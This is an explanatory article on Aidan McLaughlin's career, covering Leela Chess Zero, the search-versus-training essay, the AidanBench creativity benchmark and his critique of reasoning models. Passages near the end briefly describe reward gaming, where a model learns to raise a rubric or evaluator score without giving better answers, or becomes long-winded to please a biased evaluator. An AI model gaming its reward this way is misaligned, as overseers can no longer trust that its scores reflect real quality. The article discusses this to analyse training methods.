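# Aidan McLaughlin: career from the startup Topology to OpenAI

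## Chess engines, the startup Topology and an essay on search, 2018 to 2024

Aidan McLaughlin is an AI researcher at OpenAI and a widely read commentator on AI on X. Before joining OpenAI in 2025, he led the startup Topology and, with two co-authors, created AidanBench, a creativity test for language models. His public work grew out of an earlier interest in chess engines. Most information about those early years comes from his own website and essays.

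### Training and search

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers train it in stages, which a chess network can illustrate. Suppose a network learns from several million recorded games to guess the next move. It then plays like the people in those games, mistakes included. This corresponds to pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers might then adjust the chess network to win more often, or to play at a strength that suits beginners. This corresponds to post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant with particular skills and manners.

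Much post-training relies on reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn reward. Chess suits this method well because every game ends in a clear win, draw or loss.

Search means spending more computation on a question when it is asked, after training is finished. A chess engine searches by playing out possible continuations. Since it can rarely follow them all to the end of the game, it needs a value function, a rule or network that estimates how good a position is. Suppose White can capture a pawn, and the value function rates the resulting position at +1. Looking one move further, the engine finds a reply that wins White's queen and leaves a position worth −8. A quiet move leaves +0.3 after Black's best reply, so the engine now prefers it, although the value function has not changed. A better value function would also have improved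 the choice, perhaps by rating the capture as dangerous from the start. Engine builders can therefore make an engine stronger by improving either its search or its value function, and McLaughlin's best-known essay is about the trade-off between them.

### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a free, open-source chess engine that first appeared in January 2018. Gary Linscott, a developer of the rival engine Stockfish, led the project, and volunteers provided computing power. Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind. Early versions started with only the rules of chess and improved through reinforcement learning on games the engine played against itself. The resulting neural network serves as the value function. The engine looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the moves that seem best so far.

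McLaughlin writes on his site that he worked anonymously with the Leela team from 2018 to 2020, on benchmarking (measuring the strength of different versions) and "model topology" (the layout of the network). The November 2024 version of the site includes the qualifier "not as a developer", which is missing from the 2026 version. Because the work was anonymous, the account rests on his word. It is more modest than his introduction on a podcast, AI Rebels' *Conversations at the edge of AI*, as "a former mastermind behind championship-winning chess bots".

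The engine's titles are easier to check. According to his site, Leela won the "TCEC world championship" in 2019 and 2020. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) has run since 2010, and many treat it as the unofficial world championship for computers. It runs in seasons, sometimes more than one a year, and the two best engines of each season meet in a 100-game superfinal.

| Season | End of season | Superfinal | Score | Implied rating gap |
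|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | Stockfish beat Leela | 50.5–49.5 | 3 |
| 15 | May 2019 | Leela beat Stockfish | 53.5–46.5 | 24 |
| 16 | October 2019 | Stockfish beat AllieStein | 54.5–45.5 | 31 |
| 17 | April 2020 | Leela beat Stockfish | 52.5–47.5 | 17 |
| 18 | July 2020 | Stockfish beat Leela | 53.5–46.5 | 24 |
| 19 | October 2020 | Stockfish beat Leela | 54.5–45.5 | 31 |

The last column converts each score into Elo points, the usual measure of chess strength. A player rated *d* Elo points above an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, so a 100-point Elo lead corresponds to a score of about 64%.

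Leela won two titles, both by small margins. The first was the first superfinal victory for any neural-network engine. Leela never won the title two seasons in a row, and it finished third in season 16, between its two wins.

McLaughlin was president of the chess team at Miami University in Ohio, but the 2024 version of the site lists no degree or dates of study. It mentions some research before Topology on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn while they interact, and on reinforcement learning for exploring the internet's web of links.

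### Topology and the Continuous Learning Model

Descriptions of McLaughlin's startup differ. An undated AI Rebels blurb said he "now runs an AI-powered investment fund", without naming the fund. In November 2024 his site described the Topology Research Corporation as a research company that had released "the world's first Continuous Learning Model". It described his own subject as language model scaffolding, the software that developers build around a model to supply it with information and link its answers into longer pieces of work. By 2026 the site referred to his leadership in the past tense and said the company "runs an AGI-themed long-only investment fund". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and a long-only fund buys assets it expects to rise and does not bet on falling prices. Both versions of the site name Starship Ventures as the company's backer.

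The podcast blurb has no date, so the order of events is uncertain. The company may have begun as a fund, turned to research and then become a fund again, or it may have done both at once. It is a different business from Topology Ventures, the investor Casey Caruso's $75 million technology fund, which Hinchliffe (2024) described in *This 31-year-old Google alum raised $75 million for a frontier tech fund*.

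The Continuous Learning Model was meant to address three weaknesses of language models that Topology listed in its *CLM Docs*, which are also undated. A model's knowledge stops where its training data stop, it retains nothing from one conversation to the next, and it cannot learn a new skill without fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of that skill. Topology said that its model had no knowledge cut-off, retained material across conversations and could learn new skills by trial and error, without fine-tuning. It compared the system to an ordinary language model with a hippocampus, the part of the brain that organises memory, and credited the learning to "a novel algorithm that improves with scale".

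The analogy explains what the product was for more than how it worked. Topology's phrase for the model, "a natural language program", and McLaughlin's interest in scaffolding suggest, but do not confirm, that it was software wrapped around an existing language model, with its memory held outside the network. No independent test or review of the model has come to light, so there is no outside evidence of how much it retained or whether its skills improved with use. The description of the company on its 2026 site no longer mentions the model, only the fund.

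### "AI Search: The Bitter-er Lesson"

McLaughlin's essay on search seems to have reached more people than his product. It appeared in 2024, according to the *'AI chess' directory* on gwern.net, and its title refers to "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Nielsen quotes Sutton's claim that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton singles out two such methods, search and learning. He argues that researchers like to build their own expertise into systems, but that systems relying on raw computation overtake those systems over the years. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* retells his chess example, in which brute-force search on special hardware beat programs built around human chess knowledge.

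McLaughlin begins with learning, and writes that Leela is still the best example he knows of the bitter lesson, because it taught itself chess and overturned much human opinion about the game. He adds that in 2018 he and others on the team noticed that larger networks consistently beat smaller ones at judging the same positions. This was an early sign of what AI researchers now call scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as they grow. The larger networks even seemed to look several moves ahead without any search, though this is still disputed. Researchers who later examined Leela's network reported clear evidence of learned look-ahead, while *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argued against the idea that the network had learned to search.

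In 2020 the Leela team raced to train bigger networks, using computing power from corporate donors and friends' home graphics cards. The largest network was ready just before the championship, but Leela lost to Stockfish, an engine whose code in 2019 still consisted of human chess knowledge written as mathematics. McLaughlin's explanation is that "Stockfish had better search."

He extends this reasoning to language models, whose makers had by 2024 pushed learning very far, with ever larger networks and data sets, but had made little use of search. If a model could think for longer about a question, it might reach answers that would otherwise require a much larger model. The essay opens by suggesting that this might make it possible to automate AI research now, or to cure cancer without waiting for a supercomputer of 2030. AI research matters most in the argument because a model that searched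 for better ways to build models could speed up all later progress.

A companion note, "Search vs Training", quantifies the trade-off between computation used in training and in search. McLaughlin uses an "observed" ratio of 10× to 15×, meaning that ten times more computation in training helps about as much as fifteen times more in search. If the ratio held over larger increases, a hundredfold increase in training would match 225 times as much search (15 × 15), and a thousandfold increase would match 3,375 times as much. The ratio may not be the same for chess, mathematics and prose, and the larger the increase, the more the estimate depends on the ratio used.

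On these numbers, training uses computation more efficiently than search, as the note acknowledges may be the case. But search is available at once, while training a larger model is slow, and all of the search can go into one narrow problem. The number of users also matters, because training happens once and search is repeated for every question. Suppose a model took 900 fewer units of computation to train than one with ten times the training, and a single answer takes 1 unit. Raising search fifteenfold adds 14 units to each answer, so search uses less computation in total for up to 64 questions, and the extra training uses less beyond that. (This ignores the additional computation a larger model needs to run.) For a real model, one answer takes a minute fraction of the computation used in training, so the break-even point is a vast number of questions. For the same reason, McLaughlin thinks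 that if every ChatGPT user wanted ten times more computation on every query, OpenAI might as well train a model ten times larger.

He expects demand of that kind to grow. He writes that most people in 2024 were content with the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, but would want more capable models as they learned what those could do. He calls this a Jevons paradox for intelligence, after the observation that people often use more of a resource once it becomes cheaper. He also suggests that search might become better value if a system could store its answers or learn continuously from them, so that it doesn't have to repeat the same work for the next person. Topology said its product could learn continuously.

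Many others had the same idea when McLaughlin was writing. In its June 2024 issue *Is this... OpenQ\*?*, AI News, a newsletter that summarises discussion among AI developers, picked out "test-time" search as the week's longer-lasting topic. One paper it listed applied Monte Carlo tree search to a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and claimed in its title to match the much larger GPT-4 on olympiad mathematics.

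### What Stockfish's comeback owed to search

The essay relies heavily on the chess story, and the dates partly support it. Stockfish won season 18 on 3 July 2020, and *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* records that its developers added a neural network to the engine on 6 August. Stockfish therefore won that season, and season 16 the year before, by combining fast search with a value function that experts had written by hand. Goucher (2021), in *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, puts the older Stockfish at about 100 million positions a second and Leela at 40,000, a ratio of 2,500 to 1. Stockfish also uses a different search method, a form of alpha-beta search, which skips any line of play that can no longer affect the choice of move.

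Yet Stockfish had used the same kind of search when it lost to Leela in 2019 and again in April 2020. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) notes that Stockfish always had clever search algorithms and still lost in 2019. Until August 2020 the two engines traded the title by margins of a few dozen Elo points or less.

The network that arrived in August, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), replaced the hand-written value function and left alpha-beta search in place. One chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update its last calculation instead of starting afresh, and an ordinary processor can run it quickly. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined about 50 million positions a second, half as many as before, but gained about 100 Elo points. This is close to a direct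 experiment on the essay's question, because Stockfish became much stronger by giving up search speed for a better value function.

Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the first full release with the network was about 130 Elo points stronger than its predecessor. The Stockfish developers credited the gain to the network and the accompanying tuning. In the release notes for Stockfish 14, they listed a collaboration with the Leela project as one of two major advances in the network. The engine's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, says the hand-written value function was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network by the time the developers deleted it in August 2023. With a gap of that size, the stronger side is expected to score roughly 81%.

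Such figures come largely from Stockfish's matches against earlier versions of itself, and they do not translate directly into championship results against Leela. In season 19, the first superfinal after the change, Stockfish won by nine points, compared with seven in July. Leela was also improving, and the openings were different.

Stockfish combines a small network, far simpler than Leela's, with a very fast search, and it has won every main TCEC event since mid-2020. In a test on Plaskett's Puzzle, a famously hard chess problem, Stockfish 14 also found the solution far more efficiently than Leela. So McLaughlin is right that search can make up for a smaller network. But explaining Stockfish's long reign by "better search" leaves out the larger measured gain, which came from learning. The effects of search and learning are also hard to separate, because the developers trained Stockfish's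 first network on evaluations that the engine had reached by searching.

This history strengthens an objection from mxwsn, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. *The Bitter-Er Lesson*, a summary of the thread with nearly the same title as the essay, quotes mxwsn as arguing that search is only as good as its value function, that value functions are "incredibly domain-specific", and that there was little or no evidence that anyone could build one that worked well in new fields. A chess engine can estimate the worth of almost any position, and checkmate gives a definite result. A language model halfway through a proposal for a cancer drug has no comparable way to judge which line of thought to continue. Others in the thread added that language offers far more possible next steps than chess, and that "AI research" is not a well-defined space to search.

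McLaughlin's inference is safest in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. OpenAI's o1 partly confirmed it in those fields later in 2024. A program can also score some parts of the AI research he hoped to see automated, for example by measuring how fast code runs or how often a small model makes errors, but a search guided by those scores would still need some way to judge which questions were worth asking.

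## AidanBench, a test of how many different answers a model can give

In 2024, while he was leading Topology, McLaughlin and several co-authors released AidanBench, a benchmark whose questions mostly have no single right answer. A model answers the same question over and over, and it scores higher the longer it can go on without repeating itself or writing nonsense.

The project began because some models felt capable in use but did poorly on the standard tests of the time, such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH (competition problems) and "needle in a haystack" (finding one fact in a long text). McLaughlin wanted to reward creativity, reliability, attention to context and the ability to follow instructions. He later used the phrase "big model smell" for a quality that was similarly hard to define.

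Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, looked at 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% judged models on a single or best answer. Such tests cannot detect mode collapse, a model's tendency to repeat the same few answers. An essay on gwern.net, *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, argues that developers neglected variety in 2024 because hardly any benchmark penalized models for lacking it. In one test it proposes, a model writes a story, then another unlike a one-line summary of the first, and so on. The essay notes that this test resembles AidanBench.

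### How the first version worked

The first version had 25 questions. Some were practical (how to use a brick and a blanket), some historical (why Rome fell) and some speculative (how to terraform Venus). Three asked for numbers, for instance a real number between π and 4. For each question, the code ran a loop:

1. The model under test receives the question and an instruction to answer in one brief sentence. From the second round on, the prompt also contains all its earlier answers, with an instruction to give a new one.
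2. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, acts as judge and rates the answer's coherence and plausibility from 1 to 10. A rating of 3 or lower ends the question.
3. An embedding model converts the answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The code compares this list with those of the earlier answers to calculate the new answer's novelty. A novelty below 0.1 ends the question.
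4. If the answer passes both checks, the code adds its novelty to the score and goes back to the first step.

Novelty is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the new answer and any earlier one:

novelty = 1 − max cos(*e*, *eᵢ*), where cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *e* is the embedding of the new answer, and the *eᵢ* are the embeddings of the earlier answers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score depends only on the most similar earlier answer, so a near-copy of one answer scores close to 0 even if it differs greatly from the rest. The first answer automatically gets 1.0 because there are no earlier answers to compare it with.

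The following run is invented, and assumes that the judge accepts all four answers.

| Answer to "How might you use a brick and a blanket?" | Novelty | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the brick by a fire and wrap it in the blanket to warm a bed. | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hang the blanket over a rope as a tent and pin its edge with the brick. | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Hold down a picnic blanket with the brick. | 0.3 | 1.9 |
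| Use the brick to stop a picnic blanket from blowing away. | 0.08 | 1.9 (question ends) |

The final score is the sum of the scores on all 25 questions. A model that gave one sensible answer to each question and then repeated itself would score 25. The code set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero, so variety had to come mainly from how the model responded to its growing list of answers.

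### The later version

SourcePulse's *AidanBench*, a summary of the project's code, describes a later version that uses a different judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, to rate coherence out of 100. A question ends when an answer's coherence is 15 or lower or its novelty is 0.15 or lower. The score is now the number of valid answers, with no upper limit, so the run in the table would score 3 instead of 1.9.

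The new cut-offs seem to allow stranger answers but require more distance between them, although two judges may use their scales differently. Counting answers can also change which model wins. Suppose one model gives ten valid answers, each with a novelty of 0.2 after the first, and another gives four, each with 0.7 after the first. The second model wins 3.1 to 2.8 under the first version's scoring but loses 4 to 10 under the later version's. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

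### Publication and authors

*AidanBench* (2024), by McLaughlin, Anuja Uppuluri and James Campbell, appeared at the Language Gamification Workshop (2024) at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and not in the main programme. The workshop took place in Vancouver on 14 December.

McLaughlin, Uppuluri and Campbell appear on every author list for *AidanBench*, but the lists differ on a fourth name. The index ML Anthology gives only those three, while the NeurIPS page adds Richard Ren. SourcePulse instead names Yiming Yang as the fourth contributor and notes that the contributions were equal.

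### Early results

In the first results, Mistral Large 2 came first, 25% ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored below the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, which rivalled much more expensive models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. McLaughlin also found a correlation of only 0.188 between the scores and the LMSYS ranking, which orders models by people's votes between pairs of answers. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The workshop paper's abstract also reports a weak correlation with existing benchmarks.

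In April 2025, the maintainers added Llama 4 and two models known as Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha to AidanBench's public leaderboard, according to the wiki list *AI benchmarks*. The list also mentions a suggestion to use a Borda count, which would rank the models on each question and add up points for their places. This would keep one very long run of answers from dominating a model's total, as it can when scores have no ceiling.

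Another test of variety ranked the models very differently. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 models each question ten times, in separate conversations, and counted the meaningfully different answers. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 and GPT-4o-mini 2.65, although GPT-4o-mini ranked higher on AidanBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the runner-up on AidanBench, came last with 1.76. The two projects may have used different releases of these models, but their methods differed more. When the researchers showed three models their previous answers and asked for something different, as AidanBench does, all three roughly matched the variety of a group of eight people. A general instruction to give unique answers helped only slightly.

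AidanBench measures how many ideas a model can produce when it can see its earlier answers. That is useful to a person brainstorming in one long conversation, but it does not show whether a thousand people who ask the same question separately will all get the same reply. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) studied that problem with 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended queries, and found a great deal of repetition.

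### What affects the score

The judge affects the score more than its simple task suggests, because one rejection also rules out every answer that might have followed. In *AGC-Bench*, a large collection of creativity tests, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini was a much more lenient judge than Gemini 3 Flash. The rank correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.88 on one creative-writing test to 0.30 on short humorous observations. In a study of marketing ideas, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) collected 11,012 comparisons from 678 working creatives and found that three set-ups with model judges agreed only weakly and inconsistently with the human rankings.

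AidanBench is less vulnerable to this problem than those studies because its judge only has to reject nonsense and is the same for every model. But in the first version, GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and one of the models tested. If it favored answers in its own style, that may explain some of its good result.

The embedding model's task is harder because two texts can differ without offering the reader anything new. For example, a reader gains little from a second story that has the same plot as the first but different character names. Zhang and colleagues argue that embedding similarity often misses this distinction. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs of answers that people had labelled as equivalent or different. It did much better than the older similarity measures they tried, but it matched the human labels on only 71% or 79% of test pairs (the paper gives both figures).

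Embeddings are especially unsuitable for AidanBench's three numerical questions. A model could list 3.5, 3.51, 3.511 and so on indefinitely, and every answer would be correct. The question ends when the embedding model places two of these numbers close together, which has little to do with creativity. A model might also score higher by putting each number in a different sentence. The judge may miss a coherent but wrong answer such as 3.1, since its instructions concern coherence and plausibility.

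Ending a question at the first failure rewards reliability, as McLaughlin intended, but it also magnifies small differences in failure rate. If every answer has the same chance *p* of failing, the expected number of accepted answers is (1 − *p*)/*p*. That is 9 when *p* is 10% and 19 when it is 5%, so halving the failure rate roughly doubles the score.

The same rule makes the count for a single question vary widely. At a failure rate of 5%, its standard deviation is about 19.5, slightly more than the average. With 25 questions, the average count would typically vary by about a fifth from one set of questions to another. Counts for real models probably vary less, because failures become more likely as a model runs out of ideas, which makes very long runs rarer. Still, Mistral's 25% lead on a single set of questions is weak evidence that it was the more inventive model.

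In the first version, technical faults could also end a question, for example if a model's server failed three times in a row or the code could not read the judge's rating. The gwern.net essay suggests adapting a method for a related word-association test that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. A benchmark could use the pattern of repeated answers to estimate how many ideas a model has in total, so a single mistake would matter much less.

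AidanBench is also limited because it compares a model's answers only with each other. A model that gives the ten most obvious explanations for the fall of Rome can score as well as one that gives ten unusual ones. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes diversity, which is how much a model's answers vary, from novelty, which is how far an answer departs from what is common. By these definitions, AidanBench's novelty score measures diversity, and *CreativityPrism* cites AidanBench as work on response diversity.

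*The One-Word Census* (2026) measures how unusual a model's answers are compared with other models' answers, which AidanBench does not. It asks 105 models to name, for example, a cheese, and scores each answer by how rarely the other models give it. If most models say cheddar, gouda scores higher. The study distinguishes this rarity from how much a model's own answers vary, because a model can give original answers consistently, or vary at random without being original. AidanBench's temperature of zero should limit random variation, but according to the study, providers do not all apply the requested temperature in the same way.

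### A new ability or noise?

McLaughlin's correlation of 0.188 means that the LMSYS ranking accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in AidanBench scores (0.188²). AidanBench may measure something that the LMSYS votes don't, or its scores may be unreliable.

Ordinary noise in the scores would not be enough to hide a strong correlation. If only half the variation in AidanBench scores were real and the LMSYS ranking were perfectly reliable, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation from 0.188 to only about 0.27. The number of models is a more serious problem. With 20 models, for example, a measured correlation of 0.188 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.28 to 0.58. Comparing only leading models would also tend to lower the correlation, because they differ less from one another than models in general do.

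There are also reasons to expect a real difference. The gwern.net essay argues that ordinary voters often prefer the output of mode-collapsed models, at least in poetry, so a test that penalizes repetition should not agree closely with their votes. Research on model size also suggests a difference. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that larger models were better at meeting a task's requirements but not at exploring different answers. In Hou and colleagues' tests, the largest models led in creative writing and logical reasoning but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking, the production of many different ideas.

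The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Beaty and colleagues, who found 497 creativity benchmarks in the literature and ran 83 models on 67 text-based ones. A single factor explained 81.5% of the variation across six domains, from humour to science, so a model that did well in one domain usually did well in the others. The overall creativity score also correlated with a harder version of MMLU (0.62) and a test of abstract reasoning (0.55), which suggests that creativity in models is related to general ability but not identical to it.

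These results conflict less than they appear to. Averaging dozens of tests removes much of the noise and many of the quirks of each one, leaving what they have in common, but a single test of varied ideas can still produce an unusual ranking. Beaty and colleagues saw this when they scored 80 models on five tasks with embedding-based measures of novelty and diversity, the part of their work closest to AidanBench. The correlation with the overall creativity ranking was 0.56, but some models changed rank considerably. A small Mistral model rose from 69th to 3rd, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last.

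AidanBench's low correlation could therefore plausibly reflect a real and fairly narrow skill, but the 2024 figure cannot establish this. A better check would be to run the same models on new questions, with a different judge and embedding model, and see whether their ranking stayed the same.

Newer tests also measure more than the number of answers. In *TeamLLM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) class AidanBench as a single-step test that considers only final answers. Their own benchmark takes models through six linked steps, from identifying problems to writing an action plan, and trained people grade each step. They also observe that models now produce so many ideas that the number and range barely distinguish one model from another, so they rely more on detail and originality. AidanBench's later score counts ideas, and its rule against repetition makes the score harder to inflate, but an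 obvious idea still adds as much to the score as an original one.

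## A critique of reasoning models and an audience on X, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. Such models are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of thought before they answer. In his November 2024 essay *The Problem with Reasoners*, McLaughlin said the release confirmed his essay on search, and he called the o1 models the most exciting since the original GPT-4. Most of the essay, however, argues against them.

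### Why he expected reasoning models to stall

OpenAI had not published its method, but McLaughlin guessed that developers collect a large set of questions with known answers and let a language model attempt them. In his account, each step of reasoning counts as an action, and the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes reasoning models in general in much the same way in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*.

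His argument starts from the fact that reinforcement learning works best with frequent, clear reward. Mathematics, programming and school exams can supply it because code runs or fails, the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and exams have answer keys. Most other fields have no such check. McLaughlin also thought that skill in the checkable fields would not transfer to the rest, because o1-style models "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training". In his view, if the industry built reasoning models but no larger models, AI would stay at the level of GPT-4 in work such as corporate strategy, philosophy and feedback on essays.

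In high school, McLaughlin had wondered how to train a system to write philosophy essays. A teacher's grades could serve as the reward, but he thought the system could then never surpass the teacher.

McLaughlin calls such problems "sparse reward environments". The term usually refers to how rarely rewards arrive, but his argument depends more on how reliable they are. Chess has sparse rewards in the usual sense, with one result after dozens of moves, yet it suits reinforcement learning because that result is clear. A teacher could grade a philosophy essay within minutes, but another teacher might grade it differently.

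His second complaint was about the length of the models' reasoning. Stockfish can study a chess position for ten seconds or months. The o1 models typically wrote about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, and the longest chains he knew of were about 10,000. OpenAI's reasoning team told him that more reinforcement learning would fix this. McLaughlin replied in the essay that this would defeat the purpose of extra thinking, which was to avoid waiting for more training. He also feared that it would damage the models' other skills, and quoted Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher, who said that at this point in training a model's normal evaluations "have totally tanked".

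Despite this critique, he expected transformative AI "remarkably soon" and named o1-preview, the early version of o1, as his favourite model, tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He regretted that larger models had stopped appearing. In November 2023 he had expected GPT-4.5 within a month, but a year later he doubted it would ever arrive. He suspected that training runs had failed and that big models cost too much to run when their benchmark scores were hardly better.

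### The evidence he had in 2024

McLaughlin's best evidence was OpenAI's own comparison, in which o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o at personal writing and no better at editing text, although it cost six times as much. OpenAI had no obvious motive to make its new model look worse. But the result is awkward for McLaughlin too, because he believed o1-preview was the largest model OpenAI had released since GPT-4. If he was right, a larger model did worse at writing. Reinforcement learning may have cancelled out the benefit of size, but the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

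On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, o1-mini only matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. But o1-mini was small, and its size could explain the score just as well as its training. A proper test of transfer would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, but McLaughlin had no such pair from OpenAI.

McLaughlin also compared two haiku about the singularity and the reasoning behind each. DeepSeek's reasoning model r1 wrote one, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary model he had asked to reason in sentence-long steps, wrote the other. He could not tell from the reasoning which model was which. He concluded that, on most problems outside mathematics and coding, reasoning models produce the same kind of reasoning as ordinary models told to go step by step.

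One pair of poems is very little evidence, but the reasoning model did worse on the syllable count, which a program could check and which was the easiest part of the task to verify. Claude's poem has the required 5, 7 and 5 syllables, while r1's has 6, 8 and 5, even though r1 had counted the syllables in its draft and called it perfect.

McLaughlin went further and wrote that there had been no significant success in transfer learning, in which training in one area improves performance in another. This claim was too strong. Toner cites a 2022 evaluation by Liang and colleagues in which models trained on code reasoned better than text models, even on problems in ordinary language.

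### Rewards without an answer key

Toner divides the dispute into the questions of which other fields developers can grade automatically and how far skill spreads from the fields they can already grade. She also points out that a definite answer is not always easy to verify. For example, finding out whether a chemical reaction produces a certain substance takes a laboratory. Conversely, a poem that must satisfy set constraints has no single correct version, but a computer can often check the constraints instantly.

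A LessWrong user who replied to the essay found it compelling but disputed the need for easy verification. The user argued that training needs only an evaluator slightly better than the model's own guesses. The model writes several answers, the evaluator picks the one that looks best, and training makes similar answers more likely.

Simple arithmetic shows why this could work. Suppose a model writes two answers to each question, and a share *p* of its answers are good. When one answer is good and the other bad, the evaluator picks the good one with probability *q*. The share of good answers among those it picks is then:

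*p′* = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1)

If half the answers are good and the evaluator is right 55% of the time, the share of good answers rises to 52.5%. If training brings the model up to that level and the process repeats, the share reaches about 73% after ten rounds.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator's mistakes are random and that its accuracy stays the same as the answers improve. An evaluator that consistently scores long or confident essays too highly would train the model to be long-winded or overconfident, and the problem would get worse with every round.

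The same reasoning weakens McLaughlin's point about the teacher. A teacher who could not write a great essay may still recognise one, so a student could become a better writer than the teacher. Toner calls the difference in difficulty between creating work and judging it the "generation-verification gap". The student still could not learn distinctions the teacher cannot see.

By 2026 many researchers were trying to use this gap, which *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) names in its subtitle. Their usual tool is a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model checks one by one. A rubric for a philosophy essay might give two points for a clear thesis, three for answering the best objection and one for accurate quotation. An essay that met only the first and last criteria would earn three of the six points, for a reward of 0.5. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning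 in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) draws on subject experts for rubrics that provide more frequent rewards.

Rubrics can also help where automatic checks exist. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed problems worked better than using either alone. But *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that methods which reduce each answer to a single score are still vulnerable to reward gaming, in which a model learns to raise its score without giving better answers. Its own method compares answers in pairs.

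Models are not yet dependable judges of open-ended work. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test whether a model can identify the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 matched their preferences 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so Fable 5 may have had the small advantage over chance that the LessWrong reply's argument depends on, or almost none.

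### Does the skill transfer?

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made the before-and-after comparison that the 2024 essay lacked. They compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning, each with its own starting model, on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely, with eight models becoming less accurate even in their own fields and six improving outside them.

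The researchers also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on other subjects. The mathematics copy also improved at programming, but both it and the programming copy got worse at a group of tests covering law, finance and medicine. During the mathematics training, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar fields widened before levelling off.

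This supports McLaughlin's claim that transfer is limited, but not the stronger claim that it never happens. The models were small, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The model in the training experiment had already learned from r1's output, so it may have gained the most transferable habits before the experiment began. The legal and medical tests have answer keys, which makes them easy to verify by McLaughlin's definition, so Hu and colleagues showed that skill can fail to spread even between fields that a computer can grade. They did not test philosophy essays or corporate strategy.

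### Open-ended work in late 2026

McLaughlin's forecast of a stall assumed that companies would stop building larger models. But OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which he had cited as the missing next step, in early 2025. Companies also began to combine ordinary and reasoning models, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7, which can vary how much it reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much of a recent model's success at open-ended work is due to its size and how much to reinforcement learning.

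Two evaluations from late 2026 help test the essay's main contrast. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models and human experts to design experiments for eight AI research problems, and had the same AI coding agent run all the experiments. They measured how much computing time each model needed to match the best expert attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

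The tasks had a clear goal but left the method open. The researchers designed them to be easy to verify, and models had access to their score on a validation set, which is data set aside for checking progress. On four tasks, the researchers also tried hiding the score and how it was calculated. The table gives efficiency relative to the experts, who always had the score.

| Model | Score visible | Score hidden |
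|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score cut efficiency by half or more, as McLaughlin's argument would suggest, but with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. When neither model could see the score, the newer one was still about nine times as efficient as the older one. That is hard to reconcile with a stall, although these tasks still had a score, and a corporate strategy may not have one.

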